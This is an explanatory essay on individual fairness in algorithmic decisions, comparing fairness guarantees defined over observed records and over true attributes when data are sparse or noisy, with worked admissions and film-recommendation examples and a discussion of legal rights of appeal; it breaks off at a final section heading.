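# Individual fairness over observed data and over true attributes when records are sparse and noisy

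## Two ways to say that similar people are treated similarly

Individual fairness is a standard for decisions that algorithms make about people, such as which applicants a college admits or which films a streaming service puts on someone's home page. It requires algorithms to treat people similarly when they are similar in the respects that matter for the decision. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) connects this standard to the Aristotelian principle that like cases deserve like treatment.

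Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the principle its mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They worried, for example, about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show each visitor. Such a rule can steer members of a minority towards worse terms without using race, because browsing history and location carry much of the same information.

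### A condition on pairs of people

Their remedy works on pairs. Take any two people, *a* and *b*, measure how different they are for the purpose at hand, and limit how differently the rule may treat them:

$$D(f(a), f(b)) \le L \cdot d(a, b)$$

Here *f* is the decision rule, *d* is the similarity metric, which gives the task-relevant distance between two people, and *D* measures the gap between their outcomes. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest gap in outcomes allowed per unit of distance. The condition must hold for every pair of people.

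The outcomes in this scheme are probabilities. A college with a hard cutoff admits the applicant a hair above it and rejects the applicant a hair below, which is the largest possible gap in treatment for almost no difference between the people. If the rule outputs a chance of admission instead, the chance can rise gradually and the condition becomes satisfiable. (Not everyone sees this as a virtue. Fleisher reports an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a strict like-cases principle would forbid sharp cutoffs most people accept, such as a minimum driving age.)

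For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can be the difference between two people's chances of a yes. For decisions with more outcomes, one option Dwork and colleagues offer is to add up the differences in probability over all the outcomes and halve the total. Suppose a service puts one film at the top of the page, and picks a western, a comedy or a thriller with chances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one viewer and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1, so *D* is 0.1.

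In Fleisher's admissions example, two applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same high school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric ignores wealth and places them 0.01 apart. An algorithm, perhaps because it learned from past admissions, gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance and the other a 0.7 chance. The 0.2 gap in treatment is twenty times what the condition allows at *L* = 1.

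At *L* = 20 the same algorithm would pass. A smaller *L* is a stricter standard, so a claim of individual fairness means little unless *L* and the metric are stated. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes that in a finite dataset where no two individuals coincide, every rule has some Lipschitz constant. That constant is the largest ratio of treatment gap to distance among all pairs. Dwork and colleagues wrote the condition without a separate *L* and let the metric set the scale, since doubling every distance has the same effect as doubling *L*. Zhang, Cen and Shah (2023) use the version above, with a separate *L*, in *Matrix Estimation for Individual Fairness*.

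The main alternative, group fairness, compares statistics such as acceptance rates across demographic groups. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) say that individual fairness is relatively rare in practice because it is difficult to choose a metric. They add that a college may have to treat similar applicants from different groups differently to equalize acceptance rates. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, attributes that conflict to blunt application of the measures rather than to opposed principles.

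### What the metric compares

The difficulty with the metric is partly moral. In Fleisher's example, somebody had to decide before any calculation that family wealth should not count. According to *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), the principle can be used in practice only after someone has specified a meaningful way to compare people.

Another question is what the metric takes as its input. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to express ground truth about how similar two people are for the task or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They imagined a public metric, open to argument, that a regulator or a civil rights organization might propose. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) has a similar aim. In its example of an algorithm that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, the metric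 should measure how similar two X-rays actually are in their pneumonia-related features. The paper also acknowledges that learning such a metric from observed data is an ill-posed problem without further context.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, describe two influential follow-ups that assumed a weighted distance over the recorded attributes and learned only the weights. They object that this gives up much of the original idea, and use academic hiring as an example. Successful researchers in programming languages typically collect fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so two equally strong candidates, one from each field, can be far apart in recorded citations but close in the quality the recruiter cares about.

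If records were complete and exact, and listed everything that matters, it would make no difference whether the metric compared records or people. Real records do not meet these conditions. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, count 1,527,328 first-year applicants through the Common App, a platform for applying to roughly 1,150 colleges. Only 5% of those colleges require a standardized test score. The College Investor, a personal finance site, cites the report's chart as showing that 779,300 applicants reported a score and 748,028 did not. The test score is therefore missing for about 49% of applicants.

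Where a score does exist, it is a rough measurement. The College Board, which runs the SAT, tells students that a range represents their ability better than a single point. It bases the range on how much a student's score would likely vary if they took another version of the test under identical conditions.

Records of film ratings are far emptier. GroupLens, the research group behind the recommendation site MovieLens, has released a dataset of 32,000,204 ratings by 200,948 users across 87,585 films. A table of every user against every film would have about 17.6 billion entries, so the ratings fill roughly 0.18% of it. The average user has rated about 160 films.

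### A hidden table and a partial copy

Zhang and colleagues use a simple model of this situation with *m* people and *n* attributes. A matrix *A*, which nobody observes, has one row per person and one column per attribute. It holds the true attributes, on which the decision should ideally rest. For a college, these might be abilities in mathematics or public speaking. For a film service, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much user *i* really likes, or would like, film *j*. The entries are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

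The algorithm receives a second matrix of the same shape, the observed record *Z*. An observation process, such as a test centre or a user choosing which films to rate, determines which attributes get measured and with how much error. If it measures attribute *j* of person *i*, the entry *Z*<sub>ij</sub> is a noisy reading that equals the true value *A*<sub>ij</sub> on average. Otherwise the entry is empty, which Zhang and colleagues write as ∅. The density, *p*, is the share of entries that are not empty, and is about 0.0018 for the MovieLens data.

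A record can omit an attribute that the person has. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one applicant lists debate club on a resume and another does not, but the second may be just as good a public speaker. The assumption that noise averages out is less reliable. Lahoti and colleagues point out that students can take the SAT several times, paying each time, and report only their best result. The best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the true value, so the reported scores of students who can afford retakes will be biased upwards.

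The decision rule takes the whole matrix *Z* and the number *i* of the row it is deciding about, and returns an outcome *f*(*i*, *Z*), such as an admissions score between 0 and 1 or a list of predicted film ratings. It uses the whole matrix because other people's rows contain information about person *i*. Recommendation systems rely on this information when they predict a user's opinion of an unseen film from the ratings of users with similar histories.

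### The two guarantees

With two matrices there are two ways to measure how similar persons *i* and *j* are, and so two versions of individual fairness. The **observed-data guarantee** measures the distance between their records:

$$D(f(i,Z), f(j,Z)) \le L \cdot d(Z_i, Z_j) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The **true-attribute guarantee** measures the distance between the people as they really are:

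$$D(f(i,Z), f(j,Z)) \le L \cdot d(A_i, A_j) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The left-hand sides are identical. Under both guarantees the rule works from *Z* and only from *Z*; nobody is asking it to read the hidden matrix. All that changes is the distance on the right, the yardstick for the gap in treatment. (The two distances need not run on the same scale, so *L* = 1 in one line is not automatically as strict as *L* = 1 in the other.)

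A rule can coherently be held to a standard that refers to data it never receives. Dwork and colleagues remark that their approach can be used to certify that a classifier is fair, or to show that it is unfair, even when the definition of fairness depends on information the classifier lacks. An auditor with better measurements than the college had, such as scores from longer tests, could check the true-attribute guarantee at least roughly.

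In admissions, the observed-data guarantee requires that two applicants with nearly identical applications have nearly the same chance of admission, even if one is a much better mathematician who had a bad morning at the test centre. The true-attribute guarantee requires that two equally able mathematicians have the same chance, even if luck on test day made their scores very different.

On a film service, the observed-data guarantee requires similar recommendations for two subscribers with almost the same ratings and viewing history, even if one of them wasn't actually watching half of those films. The true-attribute guarantee requires similar recommendations for two subscribers with the same taste, even if one has rated hundreds of films and the other only twenty, which gives the service very little evidence of the second subscriber's taste.

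Zhang and colleagues offer a sharper case: two applicants with similar true qualifications whose applications have no reported qualification in common. A small version with four attributes (mathematics, science, writing and public speaking) makes it concrete. Let the applicants be Ana and Ben, let both have a true value of 0.8 on everything, and leave out noise altogether:

| | Mathematics | Science | Writing | Speaking |
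|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, true attributes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ben, true attributes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ana, record | ∅ | ∅ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ben, record | 0.8 | 0.8 | ∅ | ∅ |

The distance between the two applicants' true attributes is zero, so the true-attribute guarantee requires exactly the same chance of admission for both, whatever the value of *L*. Yet the college holds two files that do not overlap, and nothing in either file shows that the applicants are equals. The observed-data guarantee allows their chances to differ, because any proper metric puts two different records at a distance greater than zero. The size of that distance depends on how the metric scores a blank against a number.

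Both guarantees limit differences in treatment but don't require any, so a rule that gives everyone the same outcome satisfies both. Dwork and colleagues note that such a rule always exists, and Fleisher uses the example of a college that rejects every applicant to argue that fairness requires more than individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues address the problem by choosing the rule that minimizes the decision-maker's expected loss among all those that meet the condition.

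The two guarantees are hard to meet together when a college also wants to pick good students. Suppose a third applicant, Cleo, has the same record as Ben but true values of −0.5 for writing and speaking. The true-attribute guarantee requires Ana and Ben to have the same chance of admission, since they are equally able. The observed-data guarantee requires the same of Ben and Cleo, since their files are identical. To meet both, the college must give Ana and Cleo the same chance, although they differ in both ability and files. If enough applicants are linked in this way, the college must again treat everybody alike.

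One of the two guarantees may therefore have to be loosened or given up, and there is a case for keeping each. Zhang and colleagues find the true-attribute guarantee desirable but defend the observed-data guarantee, arguing that individuals and designers generally cannot base a claim on the unknown *A* and must point to the evidence, *Z*. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. Two application files compared side by side are such evidence. But missing data are not spread evenly across applicants. Hughes and colleagues found that first-generation students, students eligible for a fee waiver and students from poorer areas remained less likely to report a test score, so a difference in treatment that the observed-data guarantee allows may reflect family circumstances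 rather than ability.

Estimation may make the choice unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues fill in the matrix using singular value thresholding before making decisions. The closer the estimate is to *A*, the less the missing entries matter, but its accuracy depends on how sparse and noisy the measurements are. When do sparse and noisy records make the two guarantees conflict, and which one should a college or a film service keep when it cannot keep both?

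## How missing entries and noise distort the distance between people

The two guarantees conflict when the distance between two records differs from the distance between the two people. If entries go missing purely by chance, a short calculation gives the size of that difference.

### The expected distance between two records

Assume the simplest observation process, which measures each attribute of each person with probability *p*, independently of everything else. The errors average zero, as before, and their squares average σ², the noise variance. With σ² = 0.1, a reading is typically off by about 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1.

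A blank is not a number, so the distance needs a rule for blanks. The simplest rule is to write in a zero, the middle of the scale, as Zhang and colleagues do before any other processing. Now take a single attribute, with true value *a* for one person and *b* for the other. There are three cases:

- Both readings exist, with probability *p*². Their squared difference averages (*a* − *b*)² + 2σ², because each reading brings its own error.
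- Only one reading exists, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) for each person. It faces a zero, so the squared difference averages *a*² + σ² or *b*² + σ².
- Neither exists, and the difference between two zeros is zero.

Weighting each case by its probability and adding up over all *n* attributes gives the expected squared distance between the records:

$$\mathbb{E}\|Z_i - Z_j\|^2 = p^2\|A_i - A_j\|^2 + p(1-p)\left(\|A_i\|^2 + \|A_j\|^2\right) + 2np\sigma^2$$

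The squared double bars denote the sum of squares over the attributes. Only the first term depends on how different the two people are. It has a factor of *p*² because two people can be compared on an attribute only when both of their values are recorded. At a density of 0.05, this term is therefore 1/400 of the true squared distance.

The second term comes from attributes that are recorded for one person but missing for the other. It depends on how far each person's attributes lie from zero. If two applicants both have a true value of 0.8 on every attribute, and two others both have 0.1, the applicants within each pair are equal, yet the second term is 64 times as large for the stronger pair. The observed-data guarantee allows larger differences in treatment between people who are farther apart, so it lets a college treat two equally excellent applicants much more differently than two equally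 average ones. Nothing about admissions justifies this, and it happens only because zero is the middle of the scale.

The third term is measurement noise. Unlike the second, it remains when every entry is filled in.

### Twins and strangers

Suppose attributes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and σ² = 0.1. Call two people with identical true attributes twins, and two people whose attributes are unrelated strangers. The average of *a*² is then 1/3, and the average of (*a* − *b*)² for strangers is 2/3. Put into the formula, these give an expected squared distance of *np*(2(1 − *p*)/3 + 0.2) for twins and *np*(2/3 + 0.2) for strangers. The first divided by the second is

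$$\frac{1.3 - p}{1.3}$$

With perfect records, the ratio would be 0. The table gives its values for 800 attributes. It also gives the spread, first for twins and then for strangers, as one standard deviation, assuming bell-shaped noise.

| Density | Twins, mean squared distance | Strangers, mean squared distance | Ratio | Spread | Attributes seen in both records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 0.96 | 5.6 / 5.9 | 2 |
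| 0.2 | 117.3 | 138.7 | 0.85 | 9.8 / 12.2 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 192.0 | 277.3 | 0.69 | 11.6 / 18.0 | 128 |
| 1 | 160.0 | 693.3 | 0.23 | 8.0 / 31.4 | 800 |

At a density of 0.05, the mean distances to a twin and to a stranger differ by about 1.3, while a single distance is typically about 5.7 away from its mean. A given stranger's record is therefore closer than the twin's about four times in ten, so in a pool of 200 people, about 80 strangers would on average look more similar to a person than that person's twin. Each record holds about 40 readings, but two records share only about two attributes, so the comparison depends on about two pairs of noisy readings.

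More attributes help, because the gap between the means grows in proportion to *n* while the spread grows only with the square root of *n*. Increasing the density helps faster. At a density of 0.2, the gap is 21 and the spread is 10 to 12, so the twin usually looks closer. Application files are harder than this table suggests because they contain few attributes. With ten attributes and a density of 0.4, the gap is 1.1 and the spread is 1.3 to 2.0.

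The two guarantees can disagree even when twins' records are closer together than strangers' records. At a density of 0.2, the typical distance between twins' records is 92% of the distance between strangers' records (the square root of 0.85). The observed-data guarantee therefore allows a rule to treat twins almost as differently as it may treat strangers, while the true-attribute guarantee allows no difference between twins.

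### What to do with a blank

Zero may be a bad value for filling blanks. One common alternative is to compare people only on the attributes that both records contain. Another is imputation, which fills each blank with a guess. The crudest guess is the average of the recorded values in that column.

Ana, Ben and Cleo make a small test: Ana and Ben are equals whose files do not overlap, and Cleo is a weaker applicant whose file matches Ben's. The distances come out as follows:

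| Pair | True distance | Blanks as zero | Shared entries only | Blanks as column average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 1.6 | undefined | 0 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana and Cleo | 1.84 | 1.6 | undefined | 0 |

Zero-filling makes both possible errors. It separates Ana and Ben, who are equal, and places Ben and Cleo, who are unequal, at the same point. No method in the table can avoid the second error, nor can any other method that uses only the two records, because Ben's and Cleo's records are identical.

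Zero-filling can also distort the decision itself. Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, prove that in a simple linear network the average output is proportional to the share of known entries. To test this in practice, they randomly blanked out varying numbers of entries in one test record for a film-rating model and one for a hospital model. The predicted ratings shifted with the number of known ratings, although users' actual average ratings were similar however many films they had rated. The predicted probability of dying in hospital rose with the number of examinations.

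The proposed remedy divides each record by its number of known entries and multiplies it by a constant. On five disease-prediction tasks, this scored higher than filling blanks with means, medians or values from similar patients. However, it corrects only for how many entries are missing, not for which ones. Ana and Ben have two readings each, so rescaling doesn't change the distance between them.

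Comparing only shared entries looks more promising. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Collaborative Filtering for Sparse Matrix Estimation*, use the usual method of averaging the squared differences over the attributes that both people have. When entries go missing at random, the expected result is the true average squared difference plus twice the noise variance, 2σ². In the example above, this is 0.2 for twins and 0.87 for strangers, whatever the density. Sadhukhan, Paul and Dwivedi (2025), in *Adaptively-weighted Nearest Neighbors for Matrix Completion*, also estimate the noise variance and subtract it twice, which removes the offset.

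The average can be computed only over attributes recorded for both people. Borgs and colleagues put the limit for this at a density of about 1/√*n*. Well above that density, every pair shares a good number of entries, while well below it most pairs share none. For 800 attributes, the limit is about 0.035. At 0.05, just above it, about one pair in seven has no attribute in common. The computed distance between two strangers who share two attributes is 0.87, give or take 0.79.

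Measuring distance only over shared entries also causes a problem for individual fairness, because one sparse record can force a rule to treat very different people alike. Suppose one applicant has readings of 0.9 in mathematics and 0.5 in writing, another has −0.9 and 0.5, and a third has only the 0.5 in writing. The third is at distance zero from both of the others, so any rule that satisfies the fairness condition must give all three the same chance of admission, even though the first two are at opposite ends in mathematics. This can happen because a shared-entries distance is not a proper metric.

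Some researchers therefore add a penalty for features that are not recorded for both people. *Clustering with Missing Features* (2016) notes that the distance summed over shared features is essentially a lower bound on the full distance, and adds a penalty equal to the fraction of features that at least one of the two people lacks. *Numerical Data Imputation for Multimodal Data Sets* (2023) notes that scaling the shared distance up to the full number of features can still give artificially small values when few features overlap. It uses a column's standard deviation wherever a direct comparison is impossible, so a missing entry in a highly variable column adds more to the distance. Either correction keeps a sparse record from appearing close to everyone else's, but it also pushes Ana and Ben apart again, because missing features add distance even between people who are truly alike.

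Imputation gets Ana and Ben right in the table, but partly by luck, because it makes all three applicants identical. Filling blanks with column averages generally makes people look more alike, because two people with blanks in the same column receive the same value however different they are. In the example with evenly spread attributes, the column average is zero, so filling with averages would change nothing. Better guesses use the values of people with similar records, but finding those people requires the same distance that sparse data makes unreliable.

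### When the gaps depend on circumstances

So far chance alone has decided which entries are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, and the differences are easiest to see with a test score:

- **Missing completely at random:** a test centre loses some of its results. The loss has nothing to do with the students.
- **Missing at random:** poorer students report scores less often, and the file records family income. The gaps depend on something observed. (The name is unfortunate, since these gaps are not random in the everyday sense.)
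- **Missing not at random:** students who scored badly leave the score out. The gaps depend on the missing values themselves.

The distance formula extends to the second case. Let the observation process measure person *i*'s attributes with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and noise variance σ<sub>i</sub>², and person *j*'s with *p*<sub>j</sub> and σ<sub>j</sub>². With blanks set to zero, the expected squared distance becomes

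$$p_i p_j\|A_i - A_j\|^2 + p_i(1-p_j)\|A_i\|^2 + p_j(1-p_i)\|A_j\|^2 + n\left(p_i\sigma_i^2 + p_j\sigma_j^2\right)$$

Suppose a college sees 80% of the attributes of better-off applicants and 40% of those of poorer applicants, with everything else as in the earlier example. The expected squared distances per attribute are:

| Pair | Twins | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Both better-off | 0.27 | 0.69 |
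| One better-off, one poorer | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Both poorer | 0.24 | 0.35 |

In these records, equally able applicants look furthest apart when one is rich and the other poor, so the observed-data guarantee gives the college the most room to treat them differently in that case. Two poorer applicants with unrelated abilities are only slightly further apart (0.35) than a rich and a poor applicant with identical abilities (0.31). The guarantee therefore limits differences in treatment between very able and weaker applicants more tightly among the poor than among the rich.

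Collecting more attributes reduces the random spread around these averages but does not change the averages, so the college would still measure the wrong distances even with a thousand attributes per applicant.

Noise can also be systematic, as when retakes inflate the scores of students who can afford them. If retakes added 0.2 to every attribute of one twin but not the other, the squared distance between their complete records would grow by 0.04 per attribute, and more data would not average this out. Subtracting the same noise variance from every pair's squared distance would not correct it either.

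*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways such patterns of missing entries arise in medical records. Some groups have less access to care and so get fewer tests. Guidelines written for one group can fail to prompt tests for another. For example, women with heart failure may report fatigue where men more often report chest pain, so a guideline written for men may not prompt an ultrasound scan of the heart for these women. Doctors may also order or record a test only when they expect it to show something.

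The third route is an example of data missing not at random. In such cases, filling a group's blanks with the group's own observed average can be less accurate than using the population average, even though it seems to respect group differences better. Suppose doctors record weight only for underweight patients in a group whose average weight is already below that of the population. The group's observed average is then too low for its other patients, and the population average may be closer to their true weights. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the better choice depends on the correlation between a value and its chance of being recorded, which nobody can estimate from the recorded values alone.

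Imputation also erases the fact that a value was missing, which can be informative. In *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023) construct cases in which a classifier trained on imputed data must be almost 33 percentage points less accurate than one that can use which values are missing, under the same group-fairness limit. This holds for any imputation method and any amount of data. One of their remedies is to add a column for each attribute that flags where its value is missing.

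This is good advice for predicting outcomes, but it can help or harm individual fairness. If the flags count as 0 or 1 in the distance, the distance between Ana and Ben grows from 1.6 to 2.56, although they are equals. A flag may help a college predict how an applicant will do, but it may also be little more than a marker of family income.

Recent methods are designed to recover the true values even when the gaps are not random. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) drops two common assumptions, that every entry has some chance of being seen and that entries go missing independently of each other. It also estimates a separate noise variance for each entry. Its error bounds hold only under conditions on the data, so the method does not contradict Jeanselme and colleagues' point that the recorded values alone cannot determine how to fill the gaps.

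### Evidence from deliberately deleted data

The most direct way to test whether distorted records lead to unfair decisions is to delete values on purpose. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, did this with three datasets popular in fairness research, at a missingness rate of 50%. They removed values from up to two variables at a time, choosing variables strongly related to the outcome, to a sensitive attribute such as race, or to both. They repeated this for each of the three ways described above. In the missing-at-random version, disadvantaged groups lost more of their data.

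For each version they tried four treatments: dropping every incomplete row, filling blanks with the most common value, predicting the missing value by regression, and copying from the most similar rows. They trained four kinds of classifier, over 20 to 100 runs, and measured the gap in favourable decisions between the privileged and unprivileged groups overall, among people who merited one, and among people who did not.

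Overall, how data went missing had no statistically significant effect on fairness. In certain settings, however, the effect was pronounced when data were missing at random, the version that affected disadvantaged groups more. Dropping incomplete rows was the fairest treatment on average. Both dropping rows and filling gaps with the most common value could be fairer than copying values from similar rows, though they often reduced accuracy somewhat.

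This is weaker evidence about individual fairness than it may seem, because Bhatti and colleagues measured only group fairness, as they say themselves. Two groups can receive favourable decisions at the same rate even if equals, within or across the groups, are treated differently. A null result on group averages therefore does not rule out any of the distortions calculated above. The success of dropping rows is also of little help to a college, which can leave incomplete files out when it trains a model but must still decide on the applicants who sent them.

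In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) argue against deletion on other grounds, saying that leaving out people with missing values can make a model less fair. They ran 29,736 combinations of 15 treatments, 7 datasets and 6 types of model, and found no treatment that was best for every kind of missingness. Their fairness measures also compare groups, but they measured stability too, meaning how much a model's predictions change under small changes to its input. Their example is somebody who applies twice for the same job without stating a salary. If the software fills in two very different figures and the hiring decision depends on them, the same person gets two different outcomes, even though the true distance between the applications is zero.

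## The guarantee over observed data

A college can enforce the observed-data guarantee directly because it already has the application files and the chances of admission that the guarantee compares. Dwork and colleagues do this with a linear program, a standard optimization problem that minimizes a weighted sum of the unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.

### One constraint for every pair

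The decision-maker first puts a number on the loss from each possible decision about each person, such as rejecting a strong applicant. For a yes-or-no decision, the unknowns are the chances of admission, *p*<sub>i</sub>, and the program is

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i \big[\,p_i\,\text{loss}(i,\text{admit}) + (1-p_i)\,\text{loss}(i,\text{reject})\,\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad |p_i - p_j| \le L\cdot d(Z_i,Z_j)\ \text{ for all } i,j, \qquad 0\le p_i\le 1$$

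Suppose three applicants, Dina, Emil and Faye, send files containing only their mathematics scores, which are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The distance between two files is the difference in scores, and *L* is 1. Dina's and Emil's chances of admission may then differ by at most 0.2, Emil's and Faye's by at most 0.3, and Dina's and Faye's by at most 0.5. The college wants to admit only Dina. Its loss is 4 if it rejects Dina, 1 if it admits Emil and 2 if it admits Faye.

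If Dina is certain to get in, Emil's chance must be at least 0.8 and Faye's at least 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. Lowering all three chances by 0.1 would reduce the expected loss from Emil and Faye by 0.3 but add 0.4 from Dina, so the college should leave the chances unchanged. If the loss from admitting Faye were 4 instead of 2, the same step would reduce the expected loss from Emil and Faye by 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 added from Dina, and the college should keep lowering the chances until Faye's reaches zero.

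| | Dina | Emil | Faye | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *L* = 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| *L* = 1, admitting Faye costs 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| *L* = 1, original costs, only one place | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 2.23 |

Dina's chance halves from the second row to the third, although all three files stay the same. The guarantee limits how much people's chances can differ, but the college's losses determine how high those chances are. The last row adds another linear condition, that the three chances sum to 1, because real colleges have a limited number of places.

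The program can also compare chances by their ratio instead of their difference, which Dwork and colleagues consider potentially better. The gap between 1% and 2% is then as large as the gap between 20% and 40%. This version is stricter at the extremes, because if all distances are finite, nobody can have a zero chance unless everybody does.

Dwork and colleagues did not want to rely on the goodwill of the company making the decision. In their advertising example, the tracking network holds the data and applies the fairness condition, while the credit card company only supplies the losses. The company can express any preference among customers, but it cannot override the limits on how differently two people may be treated.

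The number of pairs grows quickly, and a college with 50,000 applicants has about 1.25 billion of them. The program also covers only the people in the data, so a college would have to extend the results to apply them to next year's applicants. Dwork and colleagues offer a faster method for large populations, but they prove that the guarantee can force a large loss when people differ in many independent ways. In one setting, the rule assigns each person to a representative from the same population, and the loss is the distance between them. For some populations, the average loss under the ratio version must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions, whatever the method.

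### Why a cutoff fails

Most colleges send applicants a yes or a no rather than a probability of admission, often after ranking them and setting a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple rules for a score *x* between 0 and 1. The first returns the score itself, *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the second rounds it to 0 or 1.

The first rule satisfies the guarantee at *L* = 1 because the gap in outcomes always equals the gap in scores. Rounding sends 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, so a gap of 0.02 in scores becomes a gap of 1 in outcomes, and *L* would have to be at least 50. For scores of 0.499 and 0.501 it would have to be at least 500, and no finite *L* covers every possible pair of scores.

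In a finite pool, some *L* always works, but its size depends on how close the nearest scores on either side of the cutoff are. Dina and Emil are 0.2 apart, so a cutoff between them passes at *L* = 5. With 10,000 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are about 0.0001 apart, and the same kind of cutoff needs an *L* of about 10,000, a limit so loose that it protects almost nobody.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, prove a general version of this result. They call a rule fair if any two people within one threshold distance of each other get outcomes within a second threshold. They assume that recorded distances match true distances to within a small error ε, and they require the rule to be "rich", meaning that every possible outcome goes to somebody. They show that if the outcomes are separate values such as 0, 1 and 2, no rich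 rule is fair with a first threshold of δ − ε and a second of δ′, for any δ and δ′ below 1.

The proof starts from one person's record and draws a circle around it. Everyone in a small enough circle gets the same outcome. As the circle grows, it must eventually take in somebody with a different outcome, because the rule is rich. Near that edge there are two records less than δ apart with different outcomes, and different outcomes are at least 1 apart. Since records are nearly faithful, the two people are also close in their true attributes. (Measurement error can hide part of a distance as well as add to it, so strictly their true distance could be as large as δ + ε.)

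The two close records already violate the observed-data guarantee, so the proof doesn't need the last step here. It still requires that there be no wide gaps between records. If every applicant scores either below 0.3 or above 0.7, a cutoff at 0.5 doesn't separate any close records.

Randomised outcomes avoid the problem because the chance of admission can rise gradually with the score. For a given *L*, the rise from 0 to 1 must be spread over a score range of at least 1/*L*. At *L* = 10, for example, a college could reject everyone below 0.45, admit everyone above 0.55 and hold a weighted lottery in between. At *L* = 1, the lottery covers the whole scale from 0 to 1.

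The college must then actually hold the lottery. If it rounds the chances instead, admitting everyone above 0.5, it restores the cutoff. It can process the result of the draw however it likes, because Dwork and colleagues prove that any further processing, even random processing, preserves the guarantee. Because of the lottery, two applicants with identical files can receive different letters, which many people would find hard to accept.

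### Evidence and appeal

The main argument for the observed-data guarantee, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that people can point to the evidence. Suppose the college gives Dina a chance of 1 and Emil a chance of 0.5. Emil can show that their files are 0.2 apart, so under the published limit of *L* = 1 their chances should differ by at most 0.2, but they differ by 0.5. To complain under the true-attribute guarantee, Emil would have to show that he and Dina are about equally good at mathematics, and the college could reply that their scores don't prove this.

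But Emil needs to know the chances, and a rejection letter doesn't include them. One acceptance and one rejection are consistent with almost any pair of probabilities. An outside auditor therefore needs the college's figures or permission to run its rule.

Some laws already tie automated decisions to records that people can inspect and correct. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer, CK. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, but the information the company later gave CK suggested very good credit.

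The court held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to make sure their data are correct. It also entitles them to an explanation clear enough to let them contest the decision, and a complex formula doesn't count as one. The court suggested it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

The observed-data guarantee supports a similar kind of explanation. The college can tell Emil that, at *L* = 1, an applicant who scored 0.1 higher had a chance at most 0.1 higher. It cannot promise that Emil's own chance would have risen by at most 0.1 if he had scored 0.1 higher, because the guarantee applies to two people in the same pool, and changing his file changes the pool. The college can make that stronger promise if its rule is a fixed function of the file.

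Someone who complains about unequal treatment also needs another person's file, which raises a privacy problem. In CK's case, an expert working for the Vienna court wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that believes such material contains other people's protected data or trade secrets must give it to the authority or court handling the dispute, which then decides how much the person complaining may see. A college could handle comparisons between applicants in the same way.

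The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that influence important decisions, including enrolment in education. It gives people a right to correct factually incorrect personal data and, after an adverse decision, to ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". In the version of 6 May 2026, the part of the definition of an adverse outcome that concerns prices and other terms compares a person's terms with those offered to "similarly situated consumers".

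According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The privacy organisation EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many organisations are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Both texts support the view that legal systems give people rights over what a file contains and how a decision-maker used it, though neither text requires individual fairness. The observed-data guarantee also depends on the file's contents and how they are used. A human review can also improve the file. If Ben appeals and the reviewer asks for a writing sample that his application lacked, the sample adds a measurement.

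But a right of correction mostly covers factual errors. If an applicant scored poorly because of a bad morning at the test centre, the recorded score is still accurate, so there is probably nothing to correct. A blank field isn't a false statement either.

### Costs of relying on the record

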